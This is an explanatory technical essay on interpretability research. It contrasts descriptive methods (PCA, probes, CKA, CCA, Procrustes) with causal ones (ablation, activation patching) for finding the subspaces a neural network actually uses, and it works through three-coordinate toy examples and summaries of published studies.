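# Causal and descriptive methods for finding the subspaces a neural network uses

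## What a subspace describes and what a network uses

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. The network computes these lists from the input and its weights, which are set by training. Interpretability research tries to work out what the lists contain and how the network uses them to produce its output. Much of this work looks for subspaces, which are small sets of directions in a layer's large space of possible values that carry one piece of information, such as whether a noun is singular or whether a statement is true.

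Descriptive methods record the numbers a layer produces and compute statistics from them. Causal methods change those numbers while the network is running and measure the effect on the output. The two kinds of method can disagree badly about which subspace matters, and an example layer with only three numbers shows why.

### Activations, subspaces and projections

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one input at one position. In a language model the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so a ten-token sentence gives ten activations per layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the vector that stands for the token and the outputs of all the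 layers so far. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by adding its output, which stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head, one of the parallel units that copy information between positions, often works with only 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to parts of the stream that don't overlap, and a later layer can read one part without the rest. This is the main reason to expect that a given computation uses a subspace rather than the whole vector.

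The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. So researchers work with directions, which are weighted combinations of the coordinates. A subspace is all the weighted combinations of a chosen set of directions, and its dimension, or rank, is the number of those directions that are independent. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish subspaces that line up with single neurons, which an experimenter can find by checking each neuron, from subspaces that don't, which require an additional tool to find.

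Orthogonal projection splits an activation h into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it. It uses an orthonormal basis for the subspace, which is a set of directions that span it, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, then Uᵀh lists the coordinates of h along them, and multiplying by U turns those coordinates back into a full-length vector. The projection is therefore P = UUᵀ, where Ph is the part of h inside the subspace and h − Ph is the part outside. With a single direction u of length one, Ph is (u·h)u.

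### High variance, readable, used

A direction can matter in three senses, none of which guarantees another. Activations may have high variance along it across inputs. It may be possible to read a variable from it. Or later layers may use it, in the sense that changing the component along it would change the output.

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which vary independently around zero with variances 100, 4 and 1, and suppose the rest of the network computes

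y = 2h₂ + 5h₃.

The total variance is 105. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, ranks h₁ first and h₂ second, and together they account for 104/105 of the variance, or 99%. The variance of y is 2²·4 + 5²·1 = 16 + 25 = 41. Of this, h₂ contributes 16, and h₃, which PCA ranks last, contributes 25. The subspace with 99% of the activation variance therefore accounts for only 39% of the output variance.

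Removing h₁ doesn't change y, because y doesn't depend on it. The output y depends only on the component of h along (0, 2, 5), or, scaled to length one, u = (0, 2, 5)/√29. For example, the activation (10, 2, 1) gives y = 9, and its component along u is (0, 0.62, 1.55). Subtracting that component leaves (10, 1.38, −0.55), which gives y = 2.76 − 2.76 = 0. Removing the component along u makes y zero for every activation, because y is always √29 times u·h. The output therefore depends on a single direction, which holds about 1.3% of the activation variance.

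| Removed | Share of activation variance | Output variance left |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 95.2% | 41 of 41 |
| h₂ | 3.8% | 25 of 41 |
| h₃ | 1.0% | 16 of 41 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 99.0% | 25 of 41 |
| u = (0, 2, 5)/√29 | 1.3% | 0 of 41 |

The middle column is a descriptive measure, which can be computed from recorded activations without changing the network's computation. The right-hand column comes from an intervention, which changes an activation while the network runs and then lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Deleting a component of the activation in this way is one kind of ablation. Patching, the other common intervention, replaces the component with the corresponding one from a different input.

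Whether a variable can be read from activations is also a descriptive question. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression (usually linear) trained to recover the variable from activations. Here, a probe would recover h₁ perfectly, though the network ignores it. A probe can also partly recover the original value of y after u is removed. The activation still varies along (0, 5, −2)/√29, and because h₂ and h₃ have unequal variances, this remaining variation correlates with the original y at about 0.46. A probe would therefore explain about 21% of the variance in the original y, even though that value no longer affects the output, which is now exactly zero.

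*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example, a network that adds three integers i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe reads i + j without error from the first unit. But only the unit with the full sum feeds the output, so the network does not add i and j and then add k, although the probe result might suggest that it does.

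Training produces milder versions of these constructed examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small network had to classify two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network got both right on held-out data, and its last step was a linear classification for both. Yet in the layer just before that step, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. This is partly because the network learns the easy feature first; the gap narrowed when the experimenters trained the hard feature in advance. A plot of the top principal components shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one.

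Large language models show the same gap between variance and readability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and measured how much of the activation variance lay along the probe's direction at layer 25. This share averaged 7.5% across nine tasks and ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The highest-variance direction orthogonal to the probe's direction accounted for 26.9% on average, and for more variance than the truth direction in seven of the nine tasks. Variance and probe readability are both descriptive measures, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model uses either direction.

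Showing that a network uses a subspace requires an intervention, and the results so far are mixed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle both images and text. Probes were informative in both. Intervening on a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and intervening on 16 directions at once had no selective effect either. The probes alone did not reveal this difference. Anthropic reported in 2026 that patterns in what it calls the J-space of its Claude models causally mediate performance on certain tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. That looks like the three-coordinate example at full scale, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey,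 cautions that the report is self-published, uses proprietary checkpoints and has no identified replication.

Descriptive methods can find subspaces that matter to a network. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced a method for finding directions that two separately trained networks share. In a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, keeping 25 of those directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512 neurons. Far more neurons were needed to match this when they were chosen at random or for being the most active. The descriptive step proposed the subspace, but an intervention showed that it was enough, by projecting the layer onto the 25 directions and checking whether the classifier still worked.

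*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) gives a procedure for finding what it calls a functional encoding, one that the model uses when it makes predictions. Researchers choose a task that nobody could solve without the property in question, check that the model solves it, then try to remove the property's encoding and see whether performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) likewise studies how information influences behaviour rather than how easily it can be extracted.

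The wording of published claims often blurs the distinction between what a subspace describes and what a network uses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as more strongly causal than the evidence supports. This was a pilot study, and the result depended on judging how strongly a verb such as "encodes" implies causation. The exact share is therefore unreliable, but it seems safe to say that the ambiguity is common.

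### Necessity and sufficiency

An intervention can test whether a subspace is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The subspace is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if changing the component in that subspace alone changes the output in the expected way. In the three-coordinate example, u is both. Deleting its component makes y zero, and replacing it with the component from another input makes y exactly what it was for that other input.

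When a network stores the same information more than once, a subspace can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose two coordinates, a and b, both equal 1 on inputs where the right answer is yes and 0 where it is no, and the network answers yes whenever a + b is above 0.5. Setting a to 1 on a "no" input changes the answer to yes, so a is sufficient. But a isn't necessary, because if it is set to 0 on a "yes" input, b is still 1 and the answer stays yes.

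Raising the threshold to 1.5 reverses both results. Setting a to 0 on a "yes" input now makes the answer wrong, and setting a to 1 on a "no" input doesn't change the answer, so a is necessary but not sufficient. No probe on the recorded activations could distinguish the two networks, because the activations are identical in both.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these cases as OR and AND gates and recommends choosing the direction of the patch accordingly. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests what is necessary to maintain it.

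In both toy networks, the problem disappears if one tests the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead of either coordinate, because the output depends only on the sum. Redundancy in trained networks is harder to deal with. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, which are attention heads that do little for a task until an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the disabled head look less than a third as important as it is.

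*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for an idealised network. If each of several carriers holds enough of the difference between two inputs to flip a decision by itself, then patching any one of them flips the decision, while ablating any one may not change it. Different quantities govern the two outcomes, and without further assumptions neither bounds the other. The theorem explains how patching and ablation can disagree, but not how often they do. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient by themselves. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments that look for counterfactual dependence will systematically miss such causes. When another carrier may be sufficient, an ablation that changes nothing is therefore only weak evidence that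 the ablated carrier is irrelevant.

Joshi and colleagues argue for an even stricter use of the word "necessary". On their account, an average change over many prompts doesn't establish that the output for one particular prompt would have failed without the component. Establishing that requires specifying what else stays fixed. Neither test shows that a subspace is the only one that would have worked.

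### What a causal result is relative to

A claim that a network uses a subspace is incomplete until it names a task, a distribution of inputs, a layer, a token position and an outcome measure. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies networks wired according to maps of real brains, defines sufficiency as a property of the whole combination of model, intervention, metrics and evaluation protocol. The claim also needs to name the kind of intervention, since clamping a neuron's state and blocking its outgoing connections can have different consequences.

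Which subspace a network uses depends on the task, because most components serve some purposes and not others. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model still interacted normally but lost what the company describes as higher-order cognitive functions. The subspace also depends on the inputs, even when the weights are fixed. In the three-coordinate example, h₃ supplies 25/41 of the output variance, or 61%. On inputs where h₃ has variance 16 instead of 1, its share rises to 400/416, or 96%. The results of activation patching likewise depend on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" reveals where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence reveals where it handles the language. Neither experiment picks up what its two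 prompts have in common.

Layer and position matter because information moves between positions as it passes through the layers. If an attention head has already copied a fact from the subject of a sentence to its last word, deleting the fact at the subject leaves the copy intact. When Geiger and colleagues tested a language model on logical inference, they ran separate experiments for 14 hypothesised variables at each of 11 layers, and at several positions within each layer.

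That leaves the outcome measure. Three are common:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's answer is correct.
- Logit difference is the gap between the scores of the correct and an incorrect answer. Logits are the raw scores that the network gives to each possible token, before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.
- KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before the intervention, p, with the one after it, q. It equals the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero only if nothing has changed.

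Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and ablating a subspace shrinks the logit difference by 90%, from 2 to 0.2. The correct answer still has the higher logit, so accuracy on this input does not change. But the probability of the correct answer falls from 88% to 55%, and the KL divergence is about 0.26 nats. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report that the subspace was unnecessary.

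Each measure can mislead in a different way. Accuracy can miss a large contribution that doesn't cross the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to push the network over it. Changes in probability depend on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Logit difference avoids that problem, but an intervention that damages the network can improve it by making the network less confident in a wrong answer. KL divergence measures every deviation, including many unrelated to the task.

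The choice of outcome measure can change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, while it recalled facts, and measured how much of the effect fell on the last token of the subject's name. With the same model and the same patches, the paper's ratio for this was 4.33 when the outcome was probability and 1.22 when it was logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes little computation compared with running the network, and they trust logit difference most where the measures disagree.

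## Finding candidate subspaces and measuring their similarity

An experimenter must choose a subspace before ablating or patching it, and usually starts from recorded activations. Four common methods for finding candidates are principal component analysis, the difference of class means, the weights of a probe, and partial least squares. Each solves a different optimisation problem, so they can return different directions from the same activations. Other formulas measure the similarity between two candidate subspaces or between two whole networks.

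### What each extraction method optimises

Let h be an activation with the average subtracted, Σ the covariance matrix of h across inputs, and c the vector of covariances between each coordinate of h and a variable of interest y.

PCA uses only the activations, not y. Its first direction is the unit vector u that maximises the variance uᵀΣu, and each later direction maximises the same quantity among unit vectors orthogonal to the earlier ones. The top k directions span the k-dimensional subspace that reconstructs the activations with the least squared error.

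For a label with two values, the difference of class means is the mean activation of one class minus the mean of the other, μ₁ − μ₀. The two means are farther apart along this direction than along any other. The calculation does not account for how far each class spreads around its mean.

A linear probe minimises prediction error. With least-squares regression, its weights are w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is their covariance with the target y. The inverse of Σ gives extra weight to directions that vary little but track y reliably. It can also put weight on a coordinate uncorrelated with y because that coordinate cancels noise in another one.

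Partial least squares (PLS) maximises the covariance between u·h and y. For a fixed y, this is equivalent to maximising their correlation times the standard deviation of u·h, so PLS is a compromise between regression and PCA. Its first direction is c, scaled to length one. When y is a two-valued label, c is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, so the first PLS direction is the difference-of-means direction. To find each further direction, PLS subtracts the part of the activations that earlier directions explain and repeats the step.

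The earlier three-coordinate layer has variances 100, 4 and 1 and output y = 2h₂ + 5h₃, so c = (0, 8, 5). Dividing each entry of c by the variance of its coordinate gives w = (0, 2, 5).

| Method | Direction found | Output variance left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (1, 0, 0) | 41 of 41 |
| PLS | (0, 8, 5)/√89 | 18.6 of 41 |
| Regression probe | (0, 2, 5)/√29 | 0 of 41 |

If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, the difference of means between inputs with positive and negative y also lies along (0, 8, 5). The probe does best here because it was trained to predict the network's own output. Its direction also depends on the penalty that practitioners often put on large weights to prevent overfitting. Increasing this penalty turns the direction from (0, 2, 5) towards (0, 8, 5).

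Trained networks show similar disagreements. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* kept only the top principal components of the small network that classifies an easy feature and a hard one. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into later components.

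The same paper then took the difference between the activations predicted for a feature's presence and its absence, which for a two-valued feature is the difference of class means. Adding or subtracting multiples of that vector flipped the network's answer about the feature on every test input. It changed answers about the other feature only when the experimenters moved the activations extremely far along the hard feature's direction. The experimenters could therefore locate both features from the class means, including the one that the top two components had missed, because they already knew which feature to label.

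A feature can have a low share of variance for reasons other than complexity, which makes the bias harder to correct for. The share also fell for features that were rare in the training data and for features that came later in a transformer's output. In one type of image classifier the bias reversed, and shape took up more variance than colour although colour was easier to learn.

Showing that a linear probe can read information from a subspace also gives little reason to prefer that subspace, because many others in the same layer can pass the same test. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained linear probes on random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, a probe on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them. For large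 enough k, probes on k random neurons did about as well as probes on the top k principal components.

### Angles between subspaces of one layer

Suppose two methods propose two subspaces of the same layer. Let the columns of U and V be orthonormal bases for them. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest that remains among directions orthogonal to that pair, and so on. The overlap is the mean of the squared cosines. For two k-dimensional subspaces it equals

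overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²_F / k,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the overlap doesn't require the individual angles.

For example, let U span the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional space, with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let V have basis (2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, 2, −2)/3. The matrix UᵀV then has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). It leaves (1, 1) unchanged and shrinks (1, −1) to a third of its length, so its singular values are 1 and 1/3. The principal angles are 0° and 70.5°, and the overlap is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, or about 0.56. The squared entries of UᵀV sum to (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/9 = 10/9, and dividing by 2 gives the same overlap.

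An angle of 0° means the planes share a direction, here (1, 1, 0). Comparing the basis vectors in pairs would miss this shared direction, because none of the four cosines is above 2/3. But two planes in three dimensions always share a line, so their overlap can't fall below one half. A raw score means little without a null model, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the dimensions involved.

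Different sets of angles can also give the same mean. Two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one direction and their other angle is 90°, or if both angles are 45°, and an ablation experiment could give quite different results in the two cases. When the subspaces differ in dimension, the sum is usually divided by the smaller dimension. A line inside a plane then scores 1, although the plane contains a direction that the line lacks.

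In the three-coordinate layer, the output depends only on the direction u = (0, 2, 5)/√29. The plane of the top two principal components holds 99% of the variance, but its overlap with u is 4/29, or about 0.14. The PLS direction's overlap with u is 0.65.

Overlap doesn't depend on which basis describes each subspace, and rotating the whole space doesn't change it, but rescaling one coordinate can. In the example with two planes, shrinking the third coordinate by a factor of four raises the overlap from 0.56 to 0.83. The network would still compute exactly what it did before if its later weights multiplied that coordinate by four.

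### Comparing two networks by their responses

Principal angles only make sense when both subspaces lie in the same activation space. Two networks with different random starting weights have no common coordinates, so the seventh neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of the other. Researchers instead compare the networks' responses to the same n inputs. Let X be the table of responses from one layer of the first network, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron, and the mean subtracted from every column. Let Y be the corresponding table from the other network.

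Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combination of columns in X and the weighted combination in Y that correlate most strongly, then repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of X and Y, the canonical correlations ρᵢ are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) gives the mean squared correlation as ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / p₁, where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. This is the overlap formula again, but each vector here is a list of n responses, one per input. CCA therefore compares sets of response patterns and does not measure angles between directions in activation space.

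Canonical correlations tend to be noisy in directions that carry little variance, so two variants of CCA give those directions less influence. SVCCA runs CCA on only the top principal components of each table, keeping enough to reach a fixed share of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components but takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum, over the neurons in X, of the absolute dot product between each neuron's responses and the i-th canonical variable.

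Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in the linear version that most papers use, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the dot product between XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is a table of how similar one network's representations are for each pair of inputs. CKA is high when inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older technique from neuroscience, also compares two such tables, often using distances instead of similarities.

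Procrustes distance measures what is left after rotating one set of responses as close as possible to the other. The minimum of ‖Y − XR‖²_F over all rotations and reflections R is

‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If one first scales X and Y so that each has a total squared size of 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2.

The scores differ in which transformations leave them unchanged. The table applies to the measures that compare networks even when X and Y undergo different transformations, but it applies to overlap only when both subspaces undergo the same one.

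| Score | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Procrustes, after scaling | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

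Researchers disagree about which of these invariances is desirable. The case for CCA is that if a fully connected layer has activations X and outgoing weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged for any invertible A, so a measure of what the network does ought to ignore A. Kornblith and colleagues reply that A affects training. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar large principal components, which CCA treats as no more important than small ones. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an index with CCA's invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation. CKA has a sampling problem too. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it tends towards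 1 as the ratio of neurons to inputs grows. Which invariance is appropriate depends on whether the claim is about function, where equal outputs matter, or geometry, where distances between inputs in activation space matter.

### Identical activations, different outputs

All of these formulas depend only on X and Y, not on the weights that read the layer. Suppose two networks produce identical three-coordinate activations, but one outputs 2h₂ + 5h₃ and the other outputs h₁. Because X = Y, CKA and every canonical correlation equal 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and PCA returns the same subspaces for both. But the two networks use orthogonal directions, and their outputs are uncorrelated. Recording activations on more inputs can't reveal this difference, because it is in the later weights.

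The scores can even rank changes in the wrong order. The next table compares the original layer with two edited versions, one without h₁ and one without the component along u.

| Removed | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | Procrustes distance | Output variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 41 of 41 |
| u | 0.9999 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 of 41 |

Deleting h₁ changes the layer drastically as measured by CKA and Procrustes distance, while deleting u hardly changes it. Yet deleting u has a much larger effect on the output than deleting h₁. CCA gives both deletions the same score because each removes one of three directions.

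The score can just as easily change while the function stays the same. Multiplying h₃ by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but CKA between the old and new layers is 0.71. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a more general case in which one representation carries strong, irrelevant noise in many extra dimensions. CKA then falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the dimension of the shared signal and P is the number of data points. With a four-dimensional signal and 10,000 data points, two networks that share the whole signal would score at most about 0.02.

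Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, constructed failures of this kind on purpose. According to a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they reduced the CKA between two identical representations to almost zero by moving the activation of a single input in one of them. They could also set CKA to values they chose while hardly changing the network's behavior. This is expected from the formula, because CKA weights each principal component by its variance, and a point far enough from the rest becomes a component by itself. If the point has moved along a direction like h₁, no later layer will respond to the change.

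CKA can also miss small changes that matter. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that altering the activations X by E lowers CKA by at most about 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F, so halving E cuts the bound to a quarter. The paper measures how much system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, alter a model's layers by counting the layers where CKA with the unprompted run drops below 0.95. This is a reasonable gauge of the size of a change, but the bound doesn't depend on E's direction, and a small E along a direction that the network uses can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

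Model stitching is one way to account for the later layers. The experimenter connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching on two image datasets and described CKA's values as harder to interpret. The paper also reported both measures on generated images that the first network represents in the same way as the real test images. On these generated images, CKA could deviate significantly from the stitching result.

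### How well the scores track behaviour

Constructed cases show what can go wrong, but finding out how often it does takes empirical tests. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran the most systematic early test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They proposed that a distance between representations should grow when something functional changes and stay small when nothing important does.

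In one experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, researchers deleted principal components from a layer, smallest first. They called the change detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between copies of the model trained from different random seeds. In the last layer, CKA didn't cross that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance crossed the threshold at about 85% of components, with probe accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

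PWCCA did badly on the other requirement. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Both failures probably come from how the scores weight components. When two representations differ only in their singular values, CKA depends on the squares of those values, so the largest dominate. CCA ignores the values, so it counts noise in minor components at full weight.

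Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance ranked models by their difference in function, across 30,480 examples. These are some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
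| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The high correlations are all in the top two rows, where "function" means the accuracy of a probe, itself a descriptive measure. In the other three rows, it means the model's own accuracy on unfamiliar test sets, and the correlations range from close to zero to moderate. Ding and colleagues point out that accuracy varied less in the last two tests, which may explain part of the drop. Procrustes had the highest average correlation over the language tests, at 0.58, narrowly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54.

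Two of the extraction experiments are also relevant to these similarity scores. Nanda and colleagues computed CKA between random subsets of neurons and the full layer, using images from several datasets. CKA was similar across datasets, although the accuracy of probes on those subsets varied considerably. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* applied RSA to pairs of networks and found that two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Pairing the networks by their RSA scores would therefore have matched them by how noisy or simple their dominant features were, rather than by task.

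### Similar representations, unequal roles

Interventions inside a network give a more direct check. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, studied GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from the few that are active. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 directions, or features. They scored every pair of features in adjacent layers by how their activity was related, using measures such as Pearson correlation. They then divided the scores into ten ranges and, for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, drew ten feature pairs at random from each range. In each feature pair, they set the earlier feature to zero and recorded how much the later one changed.

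The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures they tried, and they concluded that the scores are "at least weak indicators" of causal effect. Even this modest result needs some care. Most of the roughly six billion pairs have scores near zero, and drawing equally from every range makes strongly related pairs far more common in the sample than in the model. The outcome was also activity in the next layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether either feature affected the model's predictions. (Two of their four measures have the names "necessity" and "sufficiency", but they count how often features fire together and involve no intervention.)

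Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) criticised similarity scores themselves in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained 40 small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 normally and 20 with an extra training term that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups. Average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score differed significantly between them. However, a measure of how the neurons were organised, based on which inputs each one responds to, was 0.958 for the ordinary group and 0.502 for the specialised group.

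In the specialised networks, neurons that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other, and calculations of which neurons contributed to an answer suggested more digit-specific pathways. On heavily blurred images, the specialised networks were 28.2% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks.

The invariances partly explain this. Rotating a layer mixes its neurons completely but leaves CKA, RSA with Euclidean distances and Procrustes distance unchanged, so these measures can't be expected to track how individual neurons specialise. That is harmless in a residual stream, where the coordinates have no special status, but not in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, because there the individual neurons matter to the computation. The behavioural difference was small, though, and the contribution scores come from gradients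 and activations, not from ablations. The experiment is causal in that the researchers altered the training, but it doesn't identify a subspace that either group of networks uses. Bertram and colleagues don't claim to have found causal circuits, and they don't think their results invalidate the standard measures as descriptions of what one can read from a population.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams, numbered 0 to 3, instead of the usual one. In the middle layers, CKA showed that stream 0 resembled stream 2 and stream 1 resembled stream 3. The researchers then intervened on the activations by setting two streams to zero at a time and measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. They restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the divergence this removed.

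For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one recovered most of the loss, 81% for stream 0 and 75% for stream 2. The result was more lopsided for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%. The most evenly matched pair was streams 2 and 3, at 73% and 72%, even though they are on opposite sides of the checkerboard.

The architecture explains how two streams with very similar activations can contribute unequally. Before each layer's main computation, the model combines the four streams with learned weights, and it uses other learned weights to mix the streams and distribute the layer's output among them. If those weights differ between two streams, their contributions can differ too, like the outputs of the two networks with identical activations. Peng and colleagues describe CKA as invariant to any invertible linear map, which is wrong according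 to Kornblith and colleagues' analysis, but the rescue results don't depend on this claim. A more serious limitation is that the results come from one model and average recovery over all layers, although the checkerboard is clearest in the middle ones. Setting a stream to zero may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the information in that stream.

### Where descriptive measures are the right tool

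None of this makes the descriptive measures useless, and for some work an intervention would be a poor substitute.

Correlations take less computation to measure than the effects of ablation. Balcells and colleagues computed correlations for all six billion pairs of features by running 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and accumulating totals as they went. Testing the same pairs by ablation would have required disabling each of about 270,000 earlier features separately and rerunning the text each time, so they ablated only a sample.

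An experimenter also doesn't have to choose between outcome measures such as accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence, whose results can conflict. This helps early on, before anyone knows which behaviour a layer contributes to. Neuroscientists may have no alternative, because they often have recordings from a brain but no way to edit its activity.

Some questions are about geometry itself. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, which CCA failed to do reliably. They found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers, unlike later ones, learn similar representations even when the networks train on different datasets. Ablation would add little to these findings, because none of them is about what a network uses.

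The remaining use of these methods is to choose which subspaces to test. The evidence suggests taking candidates from more than one method, including at least one that uses labels, and not discarding a direction because it has little variance. A variance threshold also doesn't settle how many directions to keep.

A descriptive search can also find redundant features, which Balcells and colleagues acknowledge their one-at-a-time ablations would miss. If either of two earlier features can trigger a later one, both correlate with it, so both appear on the list of candidates and an experimenter can disable them together.

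## Removing a subspace and measuring what fails

How to interpret an ablation depends on what replaces the removed component and on whether the same information remains elsewhere in the activation. If a newly trained probe can still decode the variable after the ablation, the size of the drop in the network's accuracy does not show whether the network needed that variable.

### What takes the component's place

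The simplest ablation projects the subspace out. With P = UUᵀ as before and I the identity matrix, the edited activation is

h' = (I − P)h.

This sets the component inside the subspace to zero. Three alternatives put something else there:

- Mean ablation adds Pμ, where μ is the average activation.
- Resample ablation adds the component from a randomly chosen other input.
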